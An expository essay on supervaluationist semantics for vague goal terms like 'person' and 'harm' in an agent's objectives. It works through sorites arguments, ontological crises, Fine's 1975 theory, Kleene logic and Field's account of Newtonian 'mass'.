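# Supervaluationist semantics for the vague terms in an agent's goals

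## What it means for a goal to be vague

Supervaluationism is a theory about vague words, such as "bald", "heap" and "person", which have no exact boundary. It holds that a claim containing vague words is true if it is true on every acceptable way of giving those words exact boundaries, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. Fine (1975) worked this out in detail in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, and List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) still define the view in much the same way in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*.

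Most examples in this literature concern hair, colours and heaps of sand, where the answer matters little. But people also use vague words to state goals for themselves and for machines. For instance, *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) points out that AI companies train language models to regulate themselves by written principles that use terms such as "biased" and "legitimate". A person or machine then has to act on the goal, even when neither its words nor the facts settle whether an outcome meets it.

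### Agents, models and goals

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) defines an agent as anything, human or not, that acts to achieve a goal. The agent predicts the results of its actions with a model of its environment, also called an ontology, which is roughly a list of the things that exist and the states they can be in. The goal ranks those states. De Blanc writes the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every state in the model a number, but for now we can treat a goal as something a state either meets or fails.

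An agent's goal is stated in terms of the agent's model of the world. An agent can aim to keep a room at 20 degrees only if its model includes rooms and temperatures, and it can have the goal "no person is harmed" only if its model includes persons and harms. A *goal term* is any word or concept that appears in the statement of a goal, so the goal terms in the second example are "person" and "harm".

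A designer could avoid vague terms by writing the goal only in terms of the agent's inputs. "Keep the number on the reward channel high" is about as precise as goals get. De Blanc considers goals of this kind for a different reason and finds them unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the outside world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. This objection seems right, but accepting it brings vagueness back, because the words people have for what they want from the world are mostly vague.

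### Borderline cases and the sorites argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, philosophers mostly agree that a term is vague if it has borderline cases. A *borderline case* is one to which the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the relevant facts are known. For example, a day-old cat is clearly a kitten and a fifteen-year-old cat clearly isn't, but a one-year-old cat is a borderline case, and learning more about the cat wouldn't settle whether it is a kitten.

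That example comes from Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, who also has a much less comfortable one, credited to Manley. A zygote sits in an artificial incubator and develops, cell by cell, into a child that can survive on its own. At some point people will give it a higher moral status than they give a cat. Is there a particular millisecond at which it acquires that status, or a particular strand of protein that has to bind first? It's hard to believe that there is. But then the following argument gets going:

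1. It is permissible to terminate the single-celled zygote to spare a cat.
2. If it is permissible to terminate the developing human to spare a cat, it is still permissible one millisecond later.
3. The zygote develops continuously into a three-year-old.
4. So it is permissible to terminate a three-year-old to spare a cat.

Nobody accepts the conclusion, though each premise looks plausible on its own. The same argument works for the word "person". A single cell is not a person, and one millisecond never turns a non-person into a person. It follows that a three-year-old, some hundred billion milliseconds later, is not a person.

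This is a sorites argument, from the Greek *soros*, "heap". The puzzle is usually attributed to Eubulides, who posed it about grains of wheat in the fourth century BC. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) entry, such an argument needs a series of cases ordered along a dimension that decides whether the term applies (height for "tall", age for "old"). The term must be true of the first case and false of the last, and neighbouring cases must differ so little that if the term applies to one, it seems to apply to the other. When these conditions hold, the argument also runs backwards: a three-year-old is a person, so the same child a millisecond earlier was a person, and so on back to the single cell. An agent would have nobody to protect if it took its goal from the forward argument, and would have to protect every zygote if it took its goal from the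 backward one.

The obvious reply is that the millisecond premise is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician George Boolos noticed a case against such premises that does not depend on the argument's conclusion. If the step always holds, and a single cell is not a person, then neither is a three-year-old, which is absurd. But in classical logic, if the step does not always hold, it fails somewhere, so there is a last millisecond at which the developing human is not a person, which is the sharp line that seemed so incredible.

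Vagueness doesn't always involve a scale like this. Dougherty imagines Jones, who has some but not all of the capacities that make someone a paradigm of a morally responsible person: rationality, self-governance, and the ability to act on ethical reasons. Jones may be a borderline case without being at the midpoint of any scale. "Person" is plausibly vague in both ways, since development is gradual and someone can have some of the relevant capacities without the others.

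### What vagueness is not

Many cases are unclear only because somebody lacks information. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, and if it exceeds 30, he counts as obese by that test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a *relative* borderline case, meaning relative to a method of finding out. In an *absolute* borderline case, no possible method would settle the matter. Charles Sanders Peirce drew this distinction in 1902, attributing the uncertainty in absolute cases to the speaker's unsettled habits of language rather than the interpreter's ignorance. Absolute borderline cases are the ones that matter for vague goals. An agent could know the position of every molecule in the incubator and still have no answer to whether the thing inside is a person.

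Agents can also be too quick to find vagueness. One can locate where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, but an agent that stopped looking too early might treat the question as indeterminate.

Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. An ambiguous word has several meanings, and the problem is to pick one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, among others. Even after a reader has settled on emotional harm, it is often indeterminate whether a particular case counts, so the word is also vague. List and colleagues retell a nineteenth-century New York case of pure, or nearly pure, ambiguity. An inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. The fisherman owed the money if "fish" meant any sea creature, but not if it excluded mammals. Each meaning gave a clear answer about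 whales, and the court chose the first.

A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning was intended. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a speaker can't make "child" mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. That would be a stipulation, and people judge stipulations by whether they are simple, fruitful and close to existing usage, because there was no true answer about where the exact line fell. So a programmer may be able to tell an agent which sense of "harm" was intended, but if the agent asks exactly which injuries count, there may be no answer to report, and any reply will add something to the original goal.

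Finally, a term can be general, covering many different things, without being vague. "Child" covers girls and boys, and "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers with no unclear cases at all. Fine separates vagueness, ambiguity and generality with three invented predicates of whole numbers:

- A number is nice₁ if it is greater than 15 and is not nice₁ if it is less than 13. Nothing has been said about 13, 14 and 15, so nice₁ is vague.
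- Nice₂ has two separate definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14". They give opposite answers about 15, so nice₂ is ambiguous.
- A number is nice₃ if and only if it is greater than 15. That covers a great many numbers and leaves none of them in doubt, so nice₃ is merely general.

Fine roughly describes vagueness as "deficiency of meaning". The meaning of nice₁ is deficient because it doesn't settle whether the word applies to 13, 14 and 15. Deciding those cases would extend the word's meaning without changing what it already settles.

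### When the model changes

An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its model of the world and finds that its goal is not well defined in the new one. De Blanc describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. The agent then switches to quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new model, and may not appear in it at all. The agent now predicts the world better, but it can no longer tell which states of the world it was supposed to bring about. De Blanc adds that humans go through such crises too.

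To get out of the crisis, the agent needs a *translation*, a rule that determines which things in the new model count as instances of a goal term from the old one. De Blanc proposes a procedure for computing one from the structure of the two models. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to be functions of the concepts in another agent's model, and raises the same question about scientific concepts that have to remain usable after a change of theory. A translation exists where conditions like these hold, but they don't obviously hold for "person".

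Suppose an agent's first model contains only fully formed people and inanimate things, and its next model contains organisms that grow from single cells. Any sensible translation of "person" into the new model will include a healthy adult and exclude a zygote. The old usage doesn't determine how to classify the stages in between, because the old model had no such stages. Several translations then fit everything the agent used to believe about persons and disagree only about cases it had never met. We should expect vagueness in these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that people leave criteria undeveloped where they see no need for a decision, so unfamiliar cases tend to be borderline. A goal that seemed clear can therefore turn out to be vague when the agent learns some biology.

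### An example: "no person is harmed"

Suppose an agent's goal is "no person is harmed", and a human passes through four stages of development. At stage 1 it is clearly not a person, at stage 4 it clearly is, and stages 2 and 3 are borderline. Injuries come in four grades. Grade 1, such as a scratch, is clearly not harm, grade 4 clearly is, and grades 2 and 3 are borderline.

A *precisification* gives a vague term an exact boundary. It is *admissible* if it respects the clear cases and the logical and conceptual links between cases. For example, if stage 2 is a person, then so is stage 3. The two borderline stages could otherwise be sorted in four ways, but this link rules out counting stage 2 as a person and stage 3 as a non-person. Each of the three remaining ways sets a threshold, with personhood starting at stage 2, 3 or 4. "Harm" works the same way, with a threshold at grade 2, 3 or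 4. The goal therefore has nine joint precisifications, one for each pair of thresholds.

Now suppose exactly one injury happens. The table shows on how many of the nine precisifications the goal fails.

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stage 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stage 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Stage 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In seven of the sixteen outcomes, the goal is met on every precisification. In one, a grade 4 injury at stage 4, it fails on every precisification. In the other eight, it is met on some precisifications and not on others. A borderline term doesn't always make it unclear whether the goal is met. If a human at stage 3 gets a scratch, it is unclear whether a person was involved, but the goal is met either way. The numbers are not probabilities, because nothing in the example makes the three thresholds equally likely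 or implies that likelihood applies to them.

For simplicity, the example uses stages far coarser than the steps of a real sorites argument, so each one covers a long stretch of development. It also draws an exact line between the clear cases and the borderline ones, although "borderline" itself seems vague.

The main accounts of vagueness disagree about claims such as "the human at stage 2 is a person". On the epistemic account, one of the three thresholds is already correct, so the claim is true or false, but nobody can find out which. Timothy Williamson defends this account, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it back to the Stoic Chrysippus. On degree theories, the claim is true to some degree between 0 and 1, and the same claim about stage 3 is true to a higher degree. In three-valued logics, the claim has a third value, "indefinite", and the value of any longer sentence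 depends only on the values of its parts. On supervaluationism, the claim is neither true nor false, because all three thresholds are admissible, and a threshold at stage 2 makes it true while a threshold at stage 3 or 4 makes it false.

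## Truth on every admissible precisification, 1958 to 1975

Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, distinguish three routes by which philosophers came to this treatment of borderline claims. One began with vague words, another with names that refer to nothing, and a third with statements about an open future. Fine connected the first two by applying a method designed for empty names to vague words.

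### Toronto and Pegasus

The supervaluationist treatment of vague words begins with Henryk Mehlberg's *The Reach of Science* (1958), a book about how far scientific method extends. Mehlberg concluded that science can establish whatever anyone can know, a view that vagueness makes harder to defend. Toronto has no exact boundary, so "Toronto has an odd number of trees" may be true on one way of drawing the boundary and false on another, and counting the trees wouldn't settle it. "Toronto is in Canada" is true on every reasonable way of drawing the boundary. Sayball (2009), in *Supervaluationism, Penumbral Connections, and the Nature of Higher-Order Vagueness*, retells the example and traces the core of supervaluationism to Mehlberg. On that account, the statement about the trees is neither true nor false, so science's failure to verify it doesn't leave any truth undiscovered.

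In *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, van Fraassen (1966) set out to solve a different problem, raised by empty names. "Pegasus has a white hind leg" is a perfectly good sentence, but Pegasus doesn't exist, and van Fraassen could find no plausible reason to call the sentence true or to call it false. Some logicians had responded to such sentences by exploring logics with more than two truth values. Others assigned them a truth value arbitrarily, since the choice doesn't matter for ordinary purposes.

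Van Fraassen turned the arbitrary assignment into a method. A *classical valuation* makes every sentence true or false. It must match the facts for simple sentences whose names all refer to something, but it may assign either value to a simple sentence with an empty name. Compound sentences get their values from their parts in the usual way. A *supervaluation* assigns "true" to the sentences that are true on all these valuations, "false" to those that are false on all of them, and no value to the rest. The table adapts van Fraassen's example. Suppose that everything that exists has a white hind leg, that Dobbin exists, and that Pegasus does not.

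| Sentence | Valuation 1 | Valuation 2 | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobbin has a white hind leg | true | true | true |
| Pegasus has a white hind leg | true | false | none |
| Pegasus does not have a white hind leg | false | true | none |
| Pegasus has a white hind leg or does not | true | true | true |
| If everything has a white hind leg, Pegasus has one | true | false | none |

"Pegasus has a white hind leg or does not" is true although neither half has a truth value. Van Fraassen showed that every theorem of a standard system of logic is likewise true even when its parts have no truth value, so a language can contain sentences that are neither true nor false without requiring a nonstandard logic.

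The valuations are subject to some restrictions, however. Van Fraassen wanted "Pegasus is Pegasus" to be true and "the president of the United States is Santa Claus" to be false, which requires excluding any valuation that gets them wrong. Such exclusions are a minor part of the treatment of empty names, but most of the results for vague words depend on them.

According to Sayball, David Lewis in 1970 and Hans Kamp in 1975 pioneered applying supervaluations to vague language, and Fine's 1975 paper became the standard statement. Fine acknowledged in a note that van Fraassen had already emphasized the idea with other applications in mind. His reference list includes two works by van Fraassen and none by Mehlberg.

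### The definitions

Shapiro (2005) sets out the apparatus compactly in *primer on vagueness*. A *partial interpretation* consists of a domain, which is the things under discussion, and two non-overlapping sets for each predicate. The *extension* contains the things to which the predicate clearly applies, and the *anti-extension* contains the things to which it clearly doesn't. Anything in neither set is a borderline case. In the example goal "no person is harmed", the extension of "person" contains stage 4, its anti-extension contains stage 1, and stages 2 and 3 are borderline cases.

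One partial interpretation *extends* another if it has the same domain and keeps everything already in each extension and anti-extension, perhaps adding borderline cases to one or the other. A partial interpretation is *complete* if it leaves no borderline cases, so that every sentence is true or false by the ordinary rules of logic. The example has two borderline stages and two borderline grades of injury, so there are sixteen complete extensions. Only the nine joint precisifications are admissible, because the other seven break the link between stages 2 and 3, the link between grades 2 and 3, or both.

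Let Π be the set of complete admissible extensions, which are the precisifications. For any sentence A:

- A is super-true if and only if A is true on every member of Π.
- A is super-false if and only if A is false on every member of Π.
- A is indeterminate if and only if A is true on some members of Π and false on others.

Supervaluationists then identify truth with super-truth. Fine calls this a principle of non-pedantry, according to which "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". If a human at stage 3 gets a scratch, it would be pedantic to demand an exact definition of "person" before agreeing that no person was harmed.

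Fine also adds an operator D, read "it is definitely the case that". DA is true if A is true on every member of Π, and false otherwise. A is indeterminate exactly when DA and D(not-A) are both false. Since the truth value of DA depends on all of Π, it is the same on every precisification. For example, "stage 3 is definitely a person" is false because "stage 3 is a person" is indeterminate.

The goal "definitely, no person is harmed" would therefore be exact. It would also be stricter, met in seven of the sixteen outcomes and failed in the other nine. But it is exact only because the example draws an exact line between clear and borderline cases. If it is vague which precisifications are admissible, D is vague too.

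D is easy to misuse. On Fine's definition of consequence, DA follows from A, because whenever A is super-true, DA is super-true as well. But the conditional "if A, then DA" is not valid. Take "if stage 2 is a person, then stage 2 is definitely a person". With the threshold at stage 2, its antecedent is true and its consequent is false. So an agent may not argue that because every being either is a person or isn't, every being is either definitely a person or definitely not one, and there are no borderline persons. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, points out that validity can also be defined locally, so that an argument is valid if it preserves truth within each precisification. On the local definition, even the step from A to DA fails.

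### Making a term precise step by step

People rarely make a word completely precise all at once. A court, for example, decides how a word applies to the case in front of it and leaves other cases open. Fine represents these partial steps with a *specification space*, which is a set of points and an ordering that records which points extend which. Each point corresponds to one way of making the language more precise. The base point is the language as it stands. Complete points leave nothing unsettled, and Fine requires that every point can be extended to a complete one.

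For the word "person" in the example, there are seven points, one for each non-empty set of thresholds that might still be open:

| Thresholds still open | What has been settled |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | Nothing beyond existing usage |
| 2 and 3 | Stage 3 is a person |
| 3 and 4 | Stage 2 is not a person |
| 2 and 4 | Stages 2 and 3 have the same status |
| 2 | Stages 2 and 3 are both persons |
| 3 | Stage 3 is a person and stage 2 is not |
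| 4 | Neither stage is a person |

If the designer tells the agent that stage 3 counts as a person, the agent moves from the base point to the point where thresholds 2 and 3 are open. A grade 4 injury at stage 3, which was indeterminate, now clearly violates the goal. The other seven outcomes that were indeterminate remain so, and no settled outcome changes.

The designer could instead rule that stages 2 and 3 have the same status, without saying which. This makes the language more precise without deciding any borderline case, since each stage might still be a person or not. Fine points out that an approach with three truth values can't represent such a step. In such an approach, the only way to make a word more precise is to replace an "indefinite" with a "true" or a "false". In a specification space, one can also make a word more precise by ruling out some combinations of later decisions.

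Fine places two further conditions on truth within the space. *Fidelity* requires ordinary classical truth at complete points. *Stability* requires that a sentence that is true or false at some point keeps its truth value at every point that extends it. The rationale for stability is that people want to settle new cases without throwing out truths they have already recorded. It also lets an agent keep relying on its earlier clear verdicts when its designer answers a hard question. But the guarantee covers only changes that make a word more precise. If the designer decides that stage 4 wasn't a person after all, the meaning of "person" has changed and the old verdicts may no longer hold.

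These conditions also yield an argument for super-truth when combined with *Resolution*, the condition that any indefinite sentence could be made true and could be made false by further precisifying. If a sentence is true at every complete point, it can't be false at the base point, because by stability it would still be false at the complete points. It can't be indefinite either, because by resolution it would be false at some further point, and by stability at any complete point beyond that. So it is true at the base point. Conversely, a sentence that is true at the base point is, by stability, true at every complete point. Fine concludes that anyone who accepts the four conditions (fidelity, stability, resolution and the requirement that every point can be completed) has to accept that truth is super-truth.

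One might object to the completion requirement on the grounds that perhaps nobody could make "person" precise in every respect. Fine replies that one can understand what an exact shade of red is without being able to specify one, and can likewise talk about all the exact boundaries for a word without being able to state any of them. Fine also offers a version of the theory that needs no complete points. It counts a sentence as true if, however far people have gone in precisifying, they could go further and reach a point that makes it true. This version seems to be enough for an agent with a vague goal, which would only have to consider partial precisifications of the goal's terms.

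### Connections within a term and between terms

A *penumbral connection* is a logical or conceptual link that holds even among borderline cases. Fine distinguishes internal connections, which hold between borderline cases of a single predicate, from external ones, which hold between different predicates that share borderline cases. The standard internal example is that if Herbert is bald, so is a man with fewer hairs on his head. The standard external example is that if a blob is red, it is not pink.

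The running example has two internal connections, one between stages 2 and 3 and one between grades 2 and 3 of injury. It has no external connection between "person" and "harm", so any of the three thresholds for "person" can be combined with any of the three for "harm".

Suppose we add the term "thing", meaning a mere thing, and assume that whatever gets destroyed is either a person or a thing and never both. Stages 2 and 3 are then borderline cases of "thing" as well. On its own, "thing" would have three admissible precisifications, and combining them freely with the three for "person" would give nine pairs. The external connection between the terms leaves only three pairs, because deciding where persons begin also decides where things end. Fine compares language to a balloon in which the expansion of each part pulls the other parts into shape.

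Sayball thinks that Fine's notion of a penumbral connection is too broad. Fine counts the falsehood of "the blob is red and it is not red" as an example, although that sentence is false by logic alone and would be false even if "red" were perfectly precise. The criticism looks fair, and it affects how much one should rely on such examples. But it doesn't apply to the connections between red and pink, or between stages 2 and 3, which depend on what the words mean and matter because the cases are borderline.

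### The blob and the third truth value

A three-valued logic is simpler, because it only has to extend the usual truth tables to the value "indefinite". The most generous way of doing this is now called Strong Kleene logic, after the logician Stephen Kleene, who, as Fine notes, had a different motivation for it. The rules are as follows:

- "Not A" is true if A is false, false if A is true, and indefinite if A is indefinite.
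- "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise indefinite.
- "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise indefinite.
- "If A, then B" has the same value as "not A, or B".

These tables give a sentence a definite truth value whenever its definite parts are enough to determine one. Weaker tables make the whole sentence indefinite if any part of it is. An agent that used the weaker tables would be unsure whether a scratch at stage 3 harmed a person.

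Fine argues that even the generous tables fail. Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red, and let P be "the blob is pink" and R be "the blob is red". Both are indefinite. "P and P" means the same as P, so it is indefinite too. But "P and R" is false, because nothing can be pink and red in the same place. Both conjunctions have two indefinite parts, yet one is indefinite and the other is false. No table can give both results, because in a table the truth value of a conjunction depends only on the truth values of its parts.

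The same argument works for "or". "P or P" is indefinite, but "P or R" is true, because pink and red are the only options for the blob's colour. Adding more values doesn't help if a conjunction of two indefinite sentences must still be indefinite. Fine compares the mistake to building a logic of possibility on the three values "necessary", "impossible" and "contingent". The conjunction of two contingent sentences can be contingent or impossible, so the values of the parts don't determine the value of the whole.

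Theories that use degrees of truth have a similar problem if they give a conjunction the lower of its parts' degrees. Iacona and Iaquinto retell Timothy Williamson's example of a man drifting off to sleep. At some moment, "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are true to the same intermediate degree. By this rule, "he is awake and he is asleep" is also true to that degree, although it seems to have no chance of being true.

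To explain the difference, Fine supposes that the blob is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite because one could make both words precise so that the blob clearly fits both. That is impossible with "pink" and "red", so "the blob is pink and red" is false. The truth value of each sentence depends on how its words could be made precise together, which the tables don't take into account.

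A defender of the truth tables could reply that "nothing is both pink and red" needn't be true already. It may be a rule about drawing boundaries, which forbids speakers to make the words precise in a way that would falsify it. The defender could also ask why a sentence whose words are still imprecise should be false now just because it would be false if they were precise. Fine answers that there is no point in withholding truth from a sentence that would be true however its words were made precise.

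That answer won't persuade someone who thinks truth requires words that are already exact. But if the link between stages 2 and 3 is only a rule for future decisions, an agent can't use it as a true premise when it reasons about what to do today.

### The two methods on the running example

The table compares the two methods on six claims. The claim about killing and destruction concerns a case in which someone destroys a being at stage 2.

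| Claim | True on how many of nine | Supervaluationism | Strong Kleene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 is a person and stage 3 is not | 0 | super-false | indefinite |
| If stage 2 is a person, so is stage 3 | 9 | super-true | indefinite |
| A person was killed or a thing was destroyed | 9 | super-true | indefinite |
| Some stage is the last that is not a person | 9 | super-true | indefinite |
| A grade 3 injury to a stage 4 being harms a person | 6 | indeterminate | indefinite |
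| A grade 1 injury to a stage 3 being harms a person | 0 | super-false | false |

"Stage 2 is a person" is true only when the threshold is at stage 2, and "stage 3 is not a person" is true only when it is at stage 4. Each sentence is indeterminate, but the threshold can't be in both places, so their conjunction is super-false. The Kleene tables make the conjunction indefinite, because they determine its value only from the values of its parts, which are both indefinite.

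When someone destroys a stage 2 being, "a person was killed" is true on three of the nine precisifications, and "a thing was destroyed" is true on the other six. Their disjunction is true on all nine, so we know that the being was a person or a thing, although nothing settles which.

Both methods treat the claim about the grade 3 injury the same way. A being at stage 4 is a person wherever the threshold for "person" lies. A grade 3 injury is harm if the threshold for "harm" is at grade 2 or 3, but not if it is at grade 4. Combining those two thresholds for "harm" with the three for "person" gives six precisifications on which the claim is true.

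For an agent whose only goal is "no person is harmed", the choice of method makes no difference in any of the sixteen single-injury outcomes. The goal fails when the being is a person and the injury is harm, and those two claims are not connected. The Kleene tables are therefore enough for an agent that handles one simple goal and one injury at a time.

Supervaluation and the Kleene tables give different results when a goal combines linked claims. Suppose the goal is "no person is killed and no thing is destroyed", and the agent destroys a stage 2 being. On every precisification the agent has either killed a person or destroyed a thing, so it has clearly failed. On the Kleene tables each half of the goal is indefinite, and so is the whole. An agent that used the tables would therefore treat a clear failure as an open question. It could also treat a clear success as one. If the goal is to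 rescue a person or a thing from a fire, an agent that carries the stage 2 being out has met the goal on every precisification, but on the tables it is indefinite whether the agent has met it.

A designer could avoid these cases by writing "nothing is destroyed" or "rescue something". This works because the two vague terms together cover everything, so the designer can drop both. It won't work where the agent must treat persons and things differently and still recognise that it can't avoid both sets of duties at once.

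Supervaluationism gives better verdicts than the Kleene tables but requires more information. To use the tables, an agent needs only the status of each simple claim. To find out what is super-true, it also has to know which combinations of boundaries are admissible, and somebody has to supply the connections. Without them, the agent would be left with all sixteen complete extensions and would treat "stage 2 is a person and stage 3 is not" as indeterminate, just as it would using the tables. Supervaluationism would then do better only on claims settled by logic alone, such as "stage 2 is a person or it is not".

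The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten unconnected terms with three possible thresholds each have 59,049 joint precisifications. An agent can often avoid checking them all by reasoning directly from the connections between terms, as in the argument about the thresholds for stages 2 and 3, but it needs the connections for that too.

Supervaluationism in this form ignores the difference between "true on six of nine" and "true on one of nine". Iacona and Iaquinto develop a version that gives each precisification a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a claim's degree of truth to be the total weight of the precisifications on which it is true. If all nine weights are equal, the claim about the grade 3 injury is true to degree 2/3. For the stage 2 being, "person" gets 1/3 and "thing" gets 2/3, and since the two can't be true together, "person or thing" gets 1. This method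 preserves the connections between claims, which are lost if a conjunction simply gets the lower of its parts' degrees. That rule would make "stage 2 is a person and stage 3 is not" true to degree 1/3 when it should be 0. But the degrees are only as reliable as the weights, which still have to be justified. Iacona and Iaquinto suggest that some precisifications may be more admissible than others.

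### Classical logic and the missing millisecond

Fine writes that the theory "makes a difference to truth, but not to logic". Every precisification is an ordinary classical interpretation, so every theorem of classical logic is true on all of them. Supervaluationists therefore accept the *law of excluded middle*, the principle that every sentence of the form "A or not A" is true, but they give up *bivalence*, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. On their view, "Herbert is bald or he is not" is true even though "Herbert is bald" is neither true nor false.

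This can look like cheating, because we normally expect a true disjunction to have a true half. Fine answers with an example of ambiguity. John has gone fishing, and someone says "John went to the bank or he did not". If "bank" means the side of a river, the first half is true, and if it means a place that keeps money, the second half is true. The whole sentence is true on both meanings, but neither half is.

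Fine describes vagueness as "ambiguity on a grand and systematic scale", though he thinks people understand the two differently. They know the meanings of an ambiguous word like "bank" separately, but grasp the precisifications of a vague word together, through a common core of meaning and common rules for extending it. He compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures laid on top of one another, and a vague one to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it.

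The treatment of excluded middle also applies to the sorites argument about the zygote in the incubator. On every precisification, a non-person becomes a person at some millisecond, so the premise that this never happens is super-false and the argument is unsound. A computer formalisation entitled *Fine (1975)* reconstructs the reasoning for "bald", where the premise fails at whatever threshold a precisification sets.

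George Boolos's argument is therefore correct on this theory, and "there is a last millisecond at which the developing human is not a person" is super-true. But the last millisecond differs from one precisification to another, so no particular millisecond is definitely the last. Fine thinks this variation helps to explain why people find the premise tempting. They see that any particular cut-off would be arbitrary and conclude that there is no cut-off. Fine compares the question of which straw breaks the camel's back, where the choice of straw also looks arbitrary but involves no vagueness.

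Many philosophers find it hard to accept that there is a last millisecond even though no particular millisecond is the last, and this became one of the main objections to the theory. Fine admits that excluded middle is counterintuitive for vague sentences. He defends it partly because an adequate account of penumbral connections appears to require classical logic, and partly because intuition is little guide to what should replace it. For example, anyone who gives up "A or not A" has to decide whether to give up "if A, then A" as well, and unreformed intuitions about validity don't settle this.

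The defence assumes that the vagueness lies in words. Fine considers someone who presses a hand against closed eyes and "sees stars". Excluded middle holds if "I see many stars" is a vague description of a precise experience, but Fine thinks it should fail if the sentence is a precise description of a vague experience. Likewise, the theory applies to the indeterminacy at stage 2 if that indeterminacy comes from how people use "person". Someone who thinks that being a person is itself a vague condition, whatever words people use, has less reason to accept the theory's results.

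Fine later gave up the theory. In *The possibility of vagueness* (2015), he presents a new approach that differs from the supervaluational one he advocated in 1975, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kit Fine (1946—)* lists supervaluationism among his former views. By 2020, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was challenging the logical possibility of a borderline case. If that challenge succeeds, stages 2 and 3 could not be borderline, and supervaluationism would lose both its starting point and its verdicts. Other philosophers continued to defend the theory. In a 2005 survey of the field, Shapiro named Rosanna Keefe and Fine as its main defenders.

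## Carrying a goal term into a new theory, 1973 to 2011 and after

A change of theory can replace the very cases a term is applied to, whereas people who disagree about where personhood begins at least agree on the stages of development they are arguing about. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, published two years before Kit Fine's paper on vagueness, Hartry Field (1973) applied a method very similar to Fine's to a scientific term from a theory that had turned out to be false.

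### Newton's "mass"

Newtonian physics has one quantity called mass, while relativity has two that the word could refer to. A body's *relativistic mass* is its total energy divided by the square of the speed of light. Its *proper mass* is calculated the same way but excludes the energy of motion. For a jet flying at 250 metres per second, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newtonian physicists had no need to distinguish them. At 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25% greater than proper mass.

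According to Field, there is no fact of the matter about which of the two quantities Newton's word denoted. He says the word was "referentially indeterminate" and *partially denoted* both, so more historical information wouldn't settle the question. As Leitgeb (2023) explains in *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy*, each candidate makes some of the central claims of Newton's theory true, neither makes all of them true, and the two are equally important in relativity.

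Field's truth condition has the same form as super-truth, with assignments in place of precisifications. Each assignment matches every term with one of the things that term partially denotes, and a sentence that is true on some assignments and false on others is neither true nor false. The table applies the condition to four sentences that a Newtonian would accept.

| Sentence | "Mass" as relativistic mass | "Mass" as proper mass | Result |
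|---|---|---|---|
| Of two bodies at rest, the one with more mass is harder to set moving | true | true | true |
| A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity | true | false | neither |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | false | true | neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass does not depend on speed | false | false | false |

The last row has the same pattern as "the blob is pink and red" in Fine's example. It also explains how Newton's theory can be false as a whole although many of its sentences are true.

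Suppose an agent built on Newtonian physics has the goal of keeping every projectile's mass below one kilogram. At ordinary speeds the goal remains clear. But a projectile with a proper mass of 0.9 kilograms, moving at 60% of the speed of light, has a relativistic mass of 1.125 kilograms. Whether it violates the goal is indeterminate, and more physics won't settle the question, since the problem came to light through learning more physics.

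Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* with an older example. Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight, and people used "heavier than" almost only for things on the surface of the earth, where whatever has more mass also weighs more. A 30-kilogram rock on the moon has more mass than a 10-kilogram rock on the earth but weighs about half as much, so there is no fact about which is heavier in the old sense. Newton in effect discovered that "heavier than" was indeterminate, and Einstein then discovered the same about "more massive than". Field adds that future physicists may find distinctions that we miss.

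If that is right, a goal can be indeterminate before anyone can notice. The philosopher Steve Leeds denied this. He thought we could sensibly call terms in earlier theories indeterminate, because we can fail to find a best translation of them into our own words, but that we couldn't sensibly say this of our own terms. Field replied that physicists already have reason to suspect some of their current terms. The tensor fields in Einstein's theory of gravitation probably make no physical sense at very small scales, but nobody yet knows what should replace them. I doubt that an agent needs to settle this dispute, since it can't act on a distinction it hasn't drawn. A designer might care, because on Field's view a goal that has passed every test so far may still contain a term that a later theory will split.

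### Was there really no fact?

Field was partly answering the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that Newtonian and Einsteinian "mass" refer to different things, because Newtonian mass is conserved and Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy. If Kuhn were right, this would be the worst outcome for an agent, since nothing in its new model would be what its goal was about. Field's account preserves every verdict that is the same for both candidate referents.

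In *Against Indeterminacy* (1977), John Earman and Arthur Fine (not Kit Fine) held that Newton's word "mass" determinately denoted proper mass. One argument for this uses the four-dimensional form of relativity, where physicists define momentum as proper mass times "four-velocity", a velocity calculated using the time on a clock that travels with the body. Proper mass then satisfies both the momentum law and the claim that mass doesn't depend on speed, so it fits Newton's theory better than relativistic mass does.

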